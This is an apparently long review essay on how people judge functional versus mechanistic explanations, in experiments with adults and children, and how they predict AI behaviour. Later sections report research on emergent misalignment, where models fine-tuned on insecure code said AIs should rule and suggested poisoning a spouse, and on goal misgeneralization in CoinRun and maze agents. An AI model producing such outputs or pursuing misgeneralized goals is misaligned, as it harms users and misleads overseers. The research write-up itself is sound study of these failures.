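People who expect to reason about causes also think about causes more, and this alone may make explanations that mention causes seem better. In Experiment 3, Vasilyeva and colleagues tried to separate the effect of usefulness from that of attention by having different groups, 246 adults in all, play one of two games about invented artifacts.

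In the guessing game, participants guessed whether a hidden refrigerator lowers its temperature when food is about to go bad. Before guessing, they could ask for one hint, either about a cause (does it have a certain sensor?) or about a function (does it keep food fresh longer?). They then saw how often people guessed correctly after choosing each hint. For half of the players, the success rate was 90% to 95% with the causal hint and 55% to 60% with the functional hint. For the other half, the rates were reversed. In the shopping game, participants chose which of two features would be harder, or easier, to remember. This drew their attention to causes or functions without making either useful for guessing.

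Players who had learned that causes were the better hint rated mechanistic explanations 7.97 on average, while those who had learned that functions were better rated them 6.78 (p = 0.001). The two groups rated functional explanations about the same, at 5.95 and 6.13. The shopping game had no reliable effect on ratings of either type of explanation, even though it influenced people's choices more strongly than the guessing game did. This suggests that attention alone did not cause the effect on ratings, but the difference between the two games was only marginally significant (p = 0.098).

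Participants also rated how plausible they found seven possible aims of the study. These ratings did not predict how they judged the explanations, so participants were probably not just trying to please the experimenters.

In this experiment, usefulness changed ratings of mechanistic explanations but not functional ones. The narp experiments found the opposite asymmetry, so adults' judgments of functional explanations are not always more responsive than their judgments of mechanistic ones. Vasilyeva and colleagues speculate that people came to the guessing game preferring causal hints, so evidence in favor of functions left them undecided.

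None of this shows that an expected inference changes what people later infer. At the end of Experiment 3, participants judged whether new items had the feature, given a shared cause, function or category, and the games made no detectable difference to their answers. Vasilyeva and colleagues think the answers were probably too close to the top of the scale to reveal one. At the end of Experiment 2, people rated how likely some new explanations were to be true. According to the supplement, the museum task had no detectable effect on these ratings either, though its influence may have worn off by then.

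The 2017 experiments also bear on studies in which people come up with their own explanations, such as Vasilyeva and Coley's study of the substance in ducks. The explanations may have guided people's guesses, or people may have chosen explanations that suited the guesses they were about to make. If both happen, an explanation and the expected inference would strengthen each other. For example, a doctor who expects to treat the next patient would look for a mechanism and, after finding one, would tend to judge that patient by it. Psychologists have tested the two effects separately but apparently not together.

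### Four-year-olds and seven-year-olds

Vasil and colleagues tested 54 children aged four or five and 54 aged six or seven, in museums and preschools in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each child learned about three invented objects. Daxes, for example, have special tape on one side, which makes them sticky, which lets them pick up marbles. The experimenter then asked a puppet on a laptop why a dax is sticky. The children knew that the puppet sometimes said smart things and sometimes silly ones. It answered in one of three ways, and the child judged the answer on a four-step scale from really bad to really good:

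- "because it has special tape on one side"
- "because that way it's easy to pick up marbles"
- "because it's a dax"

The child then saw a closed box with a card that gave one fact about the object inside, either that it had the tape, that it could pick up marbles or that it was a dax. The child guessed whether the object was sticky and said whether the guess was "for sure" or "maybe", which gave a rating from 1 to 4. The card matched the puppet's explanation on one of each child's three trials.

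Overall, the children generalized more confidently when the card matched the explanation (p = 0.027). When Vasil and colleagues analyzed the three types of card separately, the effect was reliable for mechanisms (p = 0.022), marginal for functions (p = 0.095) and absent for category labels (p = 0.851). The average ratings were:

| What the hidden object shared | Ages 4–5, matching explanation | Ages 4–5, other explanation | Ages 6–7, matching explanation | Ages 6–7, other explanation |
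|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | 3.67 | 3.64 | 3.72 | 3.15 |
| Function | 3.67 | 3.44 | 3.72 | 3.22 |
| Category | 3.56 | 3.58 | 3.44 | 3.53 |

Category explanations, unsurprisingly, had no effect. A child who has learned that daxes are sticky and that the box contains a dax already has good grounds to say that the object is sticky, whatever the puppet said. Vasil and colleagues see this result as evidence against a simpler account, in which children just give higher ratings when the card matches something they have heard. On that account, "Because it's a dax" should have raised ratings, since it would be the easiest explanation to match.

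The effect seems to come from the older children, but it did not differ significantly between the age groups (p = 0.128) or with age as a continuous measure. Older children's odds of giving a higher rating were 2.79 times as great when the explanation matched (p = 0.009), compared with 1.19 times for younger children (p = 0.652). The abstract of an earlier conference paper by Vasil and colleagues reports the effect in older but not younger children. The 2022 article reports the same comparison but calls claims about development "highly tentative".

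The younger children's ratings averaged about 3.4 to 3.7 out of 4 in every condition, so a matching explanation could hardly have raised them. The children may have ignored the explanations, or they may have just said yes to most things.

### What younger children can do with explanations

The younger children's results are probably not due to a failure to tell one kind of explanation from another. In *Young children's learning and generalization of teleological and mechanistic explanations*, Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise showed 60 four- and five-year-olds a picture book about the planet Bizorm. One group heard functional explanations of five natural things, such as that Bizorm's caves are dark so that animals can hide in them. Another heard mechanistic ones, such as that the caves are dark because they have no holes to let light through. A third heard no explanations.

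The children then explained five pictures of the same kinds of thing, with these results:

- Children who had heard functional explanations gave an average of 3.20 functional explanations, compared with 0.30 for those who had heard none.
- Children who had heard mechanistic explanations gave an average of 3.00 mechanistic explanations, compared with 0.70 for those who had heard none.

Memory could explain this, so the children also explained five new things from Earth, including a desert and a volcano. Children who had heard mechanistic explanations gave 3.40 mechanistic explanations on average, compared with 2.40 for the group that had heard none, a reliable difference. Functional explanations rose from 0.35 to 1.05, which was not a reliable increase. The two increases did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that one form is easier to pick up.

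In earlier work, Kelemen gave children a single example of how a scientist would explain clouds, and it had very little effect on their later choices. Lombrozo, Bonawitz and Scalise suspect that their own attempt succeeded because they gave several examples.

Children of four and five can notice what kind of explanation they are hearing and produce more of the same kind, but they may learn to use explanations to make predictions later. Vasil and colleagues cite several studies in which young children could explain an event before they could predict it. For example, they could explain why someone had avoided contaminated food before they could predict that someone would avoid it. Explaining may be easier because the child already knows what happened.

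The link between explanation and generalization may still be weak at age eight. Vasil and colleagues quote a child from an unpublished study who said that a zebra had caught a disease from savannah grass "because it eats grass." When asked what else might have the disease, the child suggested a werewolf, because werewolves have tails too.

### Why children and adults might differ

The contrast between adults and children is less solid than it appears. The evidence that children respond more to mechanisms is that the p-value for mechanisms fell below 0.05 and the one for functions did not. Among the older children, a matching explanation raised the average rating by 0.57 points for mechanisms and 0.50 for functions. With both age groups of children combined, the average rise was slightly larger for functions (about 0.37, compared with 0.30). Vasil and colleagues analyzed the order of the ratings,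 not their averages, so their results can differ from these figures. But the averages give little reason to think that mechanisms guide children much more than functions do.

If children really do differ from adults, part of the difference could come from the simpler question the children answered. The mechanism (special tape) is a very good guide to whether something is sticky at all, because the tape makes things sticky. The function (picking up marbles) is a weaker guide, because a scoop can do that without being sticky.

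Children also rated the mechanistic explanations highest, then the functional ones, then the categorical ones, the same order as the strength of the effects on their guesses. Vasil and colleagues note that many other studies find a preference for functional explanations of artifacts, and suggest that the functions in their study were less convincing because they were unfamiliar. Earlier studies mostly used everyday objects whose functions the children knew. This would fit Lombrozo and Gwynne's suggestion that an explanation has more effect when people understand it better. But mechanistic explanations had the strongest effect in the guessing game even though they mentioned invented parts, which doesn't fit this idea neatly.

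By age six, children also have a general expectation that how one thing works tells you something about similar things. Chuey, Sheskin and Keil (2018), in *Mechanistic Knowledge Generalizes Differentially*, told 41 children aged six to nine and 31 adults about twins who had read different books on the same subject. For example, one twin had learned how clocks work, and the other had learned facts about clocks, such as where they were invented. Participants then said which twin knew more about machines, about grandfather clocks and about tulips, or whether they knew the same amount.

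Over three subjects, scores could range from −3 (always choosing the twin who knew facts) to 3 (always choosing the twin who knew how things work). For the broader category, such as machines, the average score was 0.86 at ages six and seven, 0.90 at eight and nine, and 1.65 for adults, all reliably above zero. No group thought that the twin who knew how clocks work also knew more about unrelated things such as tulips, so participants did not just think this twin was smarter. The youngest children favored the other twin there, perhaps because they wanted to be fair.

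Chuey and colleagues asked how far a person's knowledge extends, not whether a property extends to new cases. They compared knowledge of mechanisms with knowledge of miscellaneous facts, not with knowledge of functions. So their results help explain why a six-year-old might rely on a mechanism, but not why the child would rely on it more than on a function.

### Explanations that seem good

The older children in Vasil and colleagues' study also generalized more when they thought the explanation was good. Of the 54 older children, 23 gave the matching explanation the top rating, and they were more confident than the others that the hidden object had the feature (p = 0.038). Among the younger children, 36 gave the top rating, but their guesses did not differ significantly from those of the other younger children (p = 0.516).

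The experimenters did not control which children found an explanation good, so the result has more than one interpretation. Children may generalize more from explanations they find convincing, or children who tend to answer "really good" may also tend to answer "for sure." To separate these possibilities, an experimenter would need to know in advance what makes an explanation convincing.

How strongly a functional explanation guides generalization depends partly on how well a feature's form fits its supposed function. *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations* opens with the aye-aye, a primate from Madagascar that taps on logs to find grubs and pulls them out with its long, thin middle finger. According to local legend, it also enters houses at night and uses the finger to cut the aortas of sleeping people. A thin finger seems to suit both purposes, but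 only the first helps explain why aye-ayes have one.

In the first experiment, 201 adults rated how satisfying they found an explanation of an invented animal's feature, such as the large paws of yugrens. Every explanation mentioned natural selection, in a little, some or a lot of detail. Half also gave the feature's function, for example that large paws are better for balancing on rocky ground. People found more detailed explanations more satisfying when no function was given (p < 0.001), but detail made no reliable difference when one was (p = 0.10).

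This might only mean that people who had read about a function were already so satisfied that more detail could not add much. To test this possibility, the researchers had 178 adults compare a more detailed explanation with a less detailed one in a second experiment. On a scale from −3 to 3, their preference for detail was 1.80 points weaker when both explanations gave a function than when neither did. Stating that the feature "serves an important function," without saying which, weakened the preference by 1.09 points. Extra information unrelated to function had no reliable effect.

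In later experiments, how well people thought the feature suited the function best predicted how good the explanation seemed to them. This perceived fit also predicted which false functional explanations people accepted, with or without time pressure. For example, earthworms tunnel to find food and avoid the sun, and aerate the soil as a side effect. Because tunnels do aerate soil, it can be tempting to accept that earthworms tunnel for that purpose.

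Accepting the wrong function could lead to wrong guesses about new cases. Someone who believes that worms tunnel to aerate the soil might expect them to tunnel less where the soil is already loose. Someone who knows that they tunnel for food and shelter would have no reason to expect this. If people generalize more from convincing explanations, as the older children's guesses suggest, a function that fits well will strongly influence generalization even when it is false.

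No one seems to have tested whether the fit between a feature and its function affects how far people generalize. Lombrozo and Gwynne's items could be used to test this. A garment's thick cloth is more obviously suited to protecting someone from underbrush than a lamp's red LED is to attracting fireflies. If fit matters, functional explanations should have a larger effect for the garment than for the lamp.

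### Raising some guesses or lowering others

An explanation could guide generalization by making people more confident about cases that match it or less confident about cases that don't. Vasil and colleagues leave open which of these happens, because every child in their study heard an explanation and there was no neutral group for comparison.

Their results suggest that the explanations mainly lowered confidence in cases they did not match. When the explanation matched the shared mechanism or function, older and younger children gave almost the same ratings (3.72 and 3.67). When it did not match, the older children's ratings were lower, by 0.49 points for mechanisms and 0.22 for functions. But ratings of about 3.7 out of 4 had little room to rise, so the scale may have hidden an increase.

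Vasilyeva and colleagues did include a neutral group, the people with no further task, although they measured how good an explanation seemed and not how far people generalized. According to *Contextual Utility Affects Explanation Evaluation*, the differences from this group went both ways:

- In Experiment 1, expecting to reason from causes raised ratings of mechanistic explanations from 6.76 to 7.44 and lowered ratings of functional ones from 7.22 to 6.57.
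- In Experiment 2, the only reliable change was a drop in mechanistic ratings, from 6.95 to 6.19, among people who expected to identify functions.
- In Experiment 3, learning that causes were useful raised mechanistic ratings from 6.81 to 7.97 and lowered functional ones from 7.17 to 5.95. Learning that functions were useful also lowered functional ratings, to 6.13, though this was marginal.

Vasilyeva and colleagues say that these comparisons gave inconsistent results. The competition between the two kinds of explanation was more consistent. People who rated mechanistic explanations higher tended to rate functional ones lower, with correlations of −0.19 in the first two experiments and −0.21 in the guessing game. No other pair of explanation types showed this pattern in the first two experiments. Lombrozo and Gwynne did not find such a trade-off when they asked about new cases. Perhaps people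 treat the two as rivals when judging which explanation is better, but can use both when inferring what another thing is like.

It can be reasonable for an explanation to lower confidence in other cases. Many things that pick up marbles are not sticky, so a child has reason to doubt that such an object is sticky. But the older children also became less sure that objects with special tape were sticky. They gave these objects an average of 3.15 after hearing that a dax is sticky because it's a dax or so that it can pick up marbles, compared with 3.72 after hearing about the tape. Tape makes things sticky whichever explanation someone heard last, and all of the children had learned that it made daxes sticky. Hearing a true explanation that cites something else seems to have made them less confident in a good inference.

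Vasil and colleagues call this the possible "dark side" of explanations. They compare it with Bonawitz and colleagues' finding that children explore less for themselves when a teacher demonstrates something. Vasil and colleagues' puppet lacked a teacher's authority because it sometimes said silly things. They expect that an expert's explanation would affect generalization more strongly and might also restrict it more. They also cite work suggesting that broader exploration helps learners discover unusual but true explanations. An older child who has settled on one explanation may be less likely to look for these. The study doesn't show whether hearing one explanation made the children explore less, because the experimenter took away each box after the child's guess.

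## How people explain AI systems and predict what they will do

Adults explained even invented plants mostly by function, so they might explain AI systems the same way. The most direct evidence comes from a study of self-driving cars.

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, made 14 short animated videos of a blue car in traffic, seen from above. In one video, the car slows before a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In the first study, 54 people each watched seven videos, learned where the blue car was going, and answered four requests about each video:

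- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
- explain how the scenario influenced it
- describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently

The last request produces counterfactual explanations, such as that the car could have sped up if there had been no pedestrians.

In the second study, 382 other people rated the 986 answers to the last three requests. Each person watched one video and rated 13 explanations of it on five-point scales. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the ratings for detail, completeness and how satisfying the explanation was into one quality score. The raters also judged how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, how much it concerned other road users or the road itself, and whether it helped them decide when to trust the car.

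The more an explanation seemed to concern the car's goals, the higher people rated its quality and its usefulness for judging when to trust the car. Perceived purpose predicted both ratings better than anything else they judged. Even when writers only had to describe what the car did, 38% of their answers contained phrases that suggest a purpose, such as "in order to" or "wait to". That figure is rough, because the list of phrases also included "have to", which doesn't always signal a purpose.

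The evidence that purposes make explanations better is weaker than these ratings suggest. The same people judged both purpose and quality, so someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on both. The requests to the writers are a better test, because the researchers controlled them. Explanations written in answer to the question about the car's goal were rated only slightly higher than counterfactual ones, and explanations of how the scenario influenced the car were rated higher by the same amount. But the requests didn't separate the kinds of explanation cleanly, since 73% of the rated explanations contained at least two kinds.

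### Whether it matters that the driver is a machine

Gyevnar and colleagues described the blue car as a "self-driving car" to half of the writers and as a "car" to the other half. The label made no detectable difference to the quality of the explanations (p = 0.44) or to how much purpose the raters saw in them (p = 0.40), and a Bayesian comparison also favored no difference. The researchers conclude that people readily take what Dennett called the intentional stance toward self-driving cars, which means they predict and explain what the cars do by ascribing beliefs, desires and goals to them.

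But only the writers' instructions varied, while the raters' questions always mentioned a "self-driving car". So the study shows that people write similar explanations for both kinds of car, but it didn't test whether readers would judge an explanation of a human driver differently.

The study's mechanistic explanations also differ from those in the narp experiments. The writers explained how the scenario influenced the car, so they mentioned things like pedestrians and road markings. A mechanistic explanation comparable to citing a gene or a dye would describe the car's sensors or software, which the videos didn't show.

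Nobody in either study predicted what the car would do next, so the studies don't show whether a passenger who likes to hear that the car stopped "to keep pedestrians safe" is good at guessing if it will stop for a deer.

### Guessing what a language model can do

People do make such guesses about language models, the programs behind chatbots, whenever they decide what to use one for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the pattern in these guesses the human generalization function. Let b(x | f) be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that model f will answer question x correctly, and let b(x | x′, f) be the same belief after seeing its answer to another question, x′. The change in belief is

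Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f).

Someone who sees a model answer a college physics question may expect it to do elementary math correctly but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

In an online survey by Vafa and colleagues, each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models and ranged from law to logic puzzles. When questions were paired at random, most people didn't change their estimates, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that seemed likely to change people's minds. They collected 18,972 examples.

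The researchers found that they could train programs to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs. The best was a version of BERT, a small and fairly old language model, with an AUC of 0.81. This means that, given one pair that changed beliefs and one that didn't, it would rank the one that did higher 81% of the time. A program that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and one that also used whether the two questions came from the same task scored 0.69. People therefore seem to rely partly on subject matter.

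People also seem to consider a question's difficulty when they predict what a model can do. According to BERT's predictions, seeing a model fail an easy question about color makes people doubt that it can answer a hard chemistry question, but seeing it succeed on the easy question makes little difference. The average predicted probability that people would change their minds was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one.

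These are sensible ways to judge a student, but they can mislead people about a language model. Meta's Llama-2 70B worked out which position one player would have at the end of a soccer match after several players had swapped places, but it failed on an almost identical question about another player.

### When a better model is harder to judge

A more capable model can be worse in practice if people misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user may notice the first model's limits and give it only arithmetic, but see the second succeed at multivariable calculus and trust it with all of mathematics. The second model would then make mistakes on problems the user would not give the first, such as single-variable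 calculus.

To look for this effect in real models, the researchers used BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and scored each prediction by

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the belief that it will. A larger α puts more weight on the questions that the model gets wrong, which suits a cautious user who relies on the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). After rescaling so that scores run from 0 to 1, three of the eight models scored as follows:

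| Model | User needs 50% confidence | User needs 90% confidence | User needs 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the highest score of all eight models for the least cautious user and the lowest for the most cautious one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

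The differences for the cautious user are very small, though. When α is 99, nearly all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is close to the average doubt about those questions. A score of 0.379 means that the predicted belief in GPT-4 averaged about 62% on questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. GPT-4's advantage with the least cautious user may not reflect better judgment. Someone who assigned 61% to every question, whatever they had seen, would score 0.39 + 0.22a on a model with accuracy a. For a model that is right 80% of the time, that equals GPT-4's score of 0.57.

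The results are better evidence that people learn little from one answer than that they judge large models especially badly. The test paired questions at random, so the answer to one usually gave people little help in predicting the answer to the other. The eight models are also old, so the scores don't show how well people judge current ones.

Other research has found related mistakes:

- In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 laboratory experiment, people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's. It also reviews a 2024 study in which Dreyfuss and Raux found that people expect a language model to find hard whatever humans find hard.
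- *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI system's abilities to go together, and that they continue to expect this after seeing evidence against it.
- *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which compares the way people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over between tasks with what Bayes' rule recommends, describes an experiment on harmful behavior. After seeing one AI behave harmfully, people extended their distrust to all AI systems, and did so more strongly than they did for humans.

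When a model answers correctly, people may assume the cause is whatever would produce that answer in a person, such as understanding the subject, and then expect the model to succeed wherever that understanding would help. If so, they are generalizing by mechanism but have the wrong mechanism in mind. This is a guess, because Vafa and colleagues didn't ask anyone to explain the model's answers.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

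Simulatability is how useful an explanation is for predicting what a model will do. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two tests of it, which Hase and Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, someone sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, someone sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is closer to property generalization because people must extend what they know about one case to another.

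In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a test of this kind with 28 volunteers. The volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

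The volunteers' accuracy rose only slightly, from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The rise in accuracy is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which may well be due to chance.

Explanations seemed to help when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. One volunteer read that programs such as the National School Lunch Program give eligible students free or cheaper lunches, and used this to judge whether the model would say that few students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were convincing but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, which led a volunteer to conclude that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Hong and Roth use this case to illustrate how a persuasive detail can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

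Because human studies are slow, many researchers now use other language models to make the predictions, but they are poor substitutes for people. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker predicting model by about 30 percentage points and that of a stronger one by about 15. On the questions the volunteers also answered, model and human predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), explanations from ordinary models didn't help any of five predicting models. Training models to explain themselves better helped the weaker predictors and hurt the stronger ones, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Such predictors can also bypass the explanations altogether, a problem named in the full title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*.

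Earlier studies gave mixed results too. In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that models' explanations of their answers often didn't match their answers to altered questions. In 2025, Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer outputs and found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

Counterfactual explanations have done better with very simple systems. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Celar and Byrne showed people an algorithm's decisions about whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. The counterfactual explanation was that a driver who had drunk three units would have been under the limit, and the mechanistic one was that drinking five units had put the driver over it. People found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying, and Gyevnar and colleagues report that such explanations also improve users'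 predictions more. This makes sense for a rule with a single threshold, because the counterfactual explanation narrows down where the threshold lies. A self-driving car doesn't follow such a simple rule, which may be one reason the raters in the car study liked counterfactual explanations least.

### From plants and tools to AI systems

None of these studies compares functional with mechanistic explanations as a basis for forecasts. An experiment could do so by following the design of the narp experiments, replacing the speckles with a behavior of one AI system, and asking people what the system will do on new inputs.

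There seems to be no published experiment on whether explaining how an AI system works, rather than what it is for, changes people's predictions of what it will do. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) may come closest, since it uses versions of the same article that describe AI in human terms or in plain ones. But human terms can describe either how a system works or what it is for, and the study looks at perceptions of AI rather than predictions of what a system will do.

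Extending these findings from plants and tools to AI systems is therefore an inference. In its favor, Lombrozo and Gwynne found no sign that the influence of explanatory modes weakens when people move between organisms and artifacts, and the car study found that people write about a machine's purposes as readily as a driver's. One reason for doubt is that people in the narp experiments judged new kinds of thing, whereas forecasters usually judge the same AI system on new inputs. Many people also have strong opinions about AI already, which one sentence of explanation may not change much.

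Such an experiment could also measure whose forecasts were right, since researchers can run an AI system on the new inputs. The narp experiments couldn't measure this because there is no fact about whether laks have dense speckles.

### The insecure code that researchers didn't expect to matter

Experts have had at least one chance to forecast a surprising case. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported the results of fine-tuning language models, which means training finished models further on a small, specialized set of examples. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they used 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security flaw. The models learned to write insecure code, as one would expect. But when the researchers asked a model for three philosophical thoughts,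 it wrote that AIs should rule the world. When someone who had had enough of her husband asked for help, it suggested muffins laced with antifreeze.

The researchers call this emergent misalignment. A fine-tuned version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original model almost never did. Emergent misalignment differs from goal misgeneralization, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal, because the bad answers were inconsistent and didn't obviously serve any one goal.

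The controls suggest that the apparent purpose of the code mattered. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that models trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the users had requested insecure code for educational purposes.

The Decoder reports that before publication, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The researchers rated the actual results "highly surprising", particularly the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Evans described a small survey whose participants didn't know the result and didn't expect it. He knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a later paper, also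 mentions a preregistered survey in which experts failed to predict the result.

These accounts may all describe the same survey, so they shouldn't count as three separate failures. Rating a result as surprising is also a looser test than assigning it a probability. Still, the accounts are consistent with each other and with what one would expect from someone who reasons from the task, since a model's practice at writing bad code gives little obvious reason to worry about its marital advice.

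### Explaining the result afterwards

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk from April 2025, Evans offered a tentative explanation. A malicious assistant is more likely than a well-meaning one to slip security flaws into a beginner's code, so each training step that makes such code more probable may also make the model slightly more malicious in general. The model could satisfy the training by being malicious only when it writes code, but none of the examples shows good behavior elsewhere, so training doesn't push the model to limit the change to code.

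*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* supports part of this account. Models can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but misbehaving more generally is a more stable solution and fits the training data better. Researchers at OpenAI reported in June 2025 that training on insecure code or wrong medical advice can strengthen a "misaligned persona", a pattern of immoral or toxic speech that the model learned in its original training.

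Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, object that a model doesn't simply switch to an evil persona. Before any harmful training, they measured how far 822 prompts lay from the harmful training examples in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. After training, prompts that had been closer to the examples drew more evil answers. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the untrained models.

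In this account, misalignment spreads by resemblance, as the contagious disease on Rips's island did, but the resemblance is inside the model. When Li and colleagues changed the format of harmful training examples but not their content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average. When they instructed a model to be evil, distance made no difference, which is their main evidence against the persona explanation. But a persona that is stronger in some contexts than in others might also produce this pattern. Evans had already noticed that misaligned answers were more common when a question resembled the training data.

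The correlation somewhat overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the model where the correlation was strongest. They did find the pattern in many layers. The correlation also shows which prompts will draw the worst answers once a model has gone wrong, which is a different question from the one the surveyed experts failed to answer.

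### Forecasting the next surprise

Other researchers have tried to predict unintended behavior before training a model. The method in *From Data to Behavior* (2026) correctly predicted that one unwanted behavior would increase, but it predicted a rate of 23.2%, and the actual rate after training was 63.4%. Searching the training data for suspicious words or meanings gave no warning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that activations from before the harmful training could predict alignment scores after it, much as Li and colleagues did.

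Language models are not yet good at predicting how training will generalize. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested whether three models could predict if training them to show more or less of one trait would raise, lower or not change another. They predicted the right direction 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a more capable model from Anthropic, was right 64% of the time. For one of the three models, the correlation between its predictions and the actual changes was only 0.23.

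Part of the difficulty is deciding what to forecast. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that two models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers may misbehave in entirely different ways, and that the rate depends on who judges the answers and where they set the threshold for misalignment.

*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) sets a test closer to a real forecaster's problem. A forecaster learns from 12 weaker models, then predicts which kinds of misbehavior will appear in five stronger ones after training on data that is also new to the forecaster. One simple baseline predicts that a new model will misbehave if most of the 12 did after the same training. Someone using it doesn't need to know what the training was for or what it changed inside the model, and relies only on the new model being like the others.

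## Forecasting a trained system from its apparent purpose

A forecaster can predict a system's behavior from the record of other models without any idea of what the system is for. Most people do have such an idea, though, and they forecast from it. They watch what the system does, decide what purpose the behavior serves, and expect the system to serve the same purpose in new situations. If something blocks the usual route, they expect the system to find another, as Romeo does when a wall stands between him and Juliet.

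Forecasting a system from its apparent purpose works when the system does pursue that purpose and can reach it by different routes. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that came close to meeting both conditions. They put OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B into small mazes written out as text and told it to reach a goal square. In some mazes a locked door stood in the way, and the prompt explained what the door and the key were. The model fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts. Someone who knew only that the model was heading for the goal square could have predicted that it would fetch the key first.

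The same forecaster would have predicted the details less well. When the researchers removed the door but left the now-useless key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal, and one of them had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67.3% of the time, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same maze without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Reaching the goal is a good account of this model's purpose, but keys seem to attract it as well.

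### The agent that ran past the coin

A well-known failure of this kind of forecast comes from a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play it on 100,000 computer-generated levels. The network earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

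The trained agent dodged hazards and reliably reached the coin, so anyone watching would have said it was trying to get the coin. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the right-hand end of the level, dodging hazards as competently as before.

An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate alone can be misleading. *CoinRun* (2023), a later repetition of the experiment, found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent gets the coin by accident, got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters. In the original experiment, the coin may have attracted the agent somewhat, since the agent missed it less often than it would have missed an invisible one.

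Running to the end of the level could itself mean two things, heading for the wall or just heading right. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran straight through every time. They set up similar contests between rival ends in other games:

| Ends that fitted the training record | Situation that separated them | What the agent did |
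|---|---|---|
| Get the coin, or reach the end of the level | Coin in a random place | Mostly went to the end |
| Reach the wall, or move right | End wall permeable | Moved right, 114 times out of 114 |
| Find the cheese, or go to the top right corner of a maze | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Find a line, or find something yellow | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time (102 runs) |
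| Open chests, or collect keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chest |

In the last row, the agent was trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a sensible way to open chests. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them, even though half of them had no chest to open.

When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent ran past the coin much less often in testing, and more random levels helped further. Randomization took effect more gradually in the cheese maze, where the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that region was quite large.

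### Competent pursuit of the wrong end

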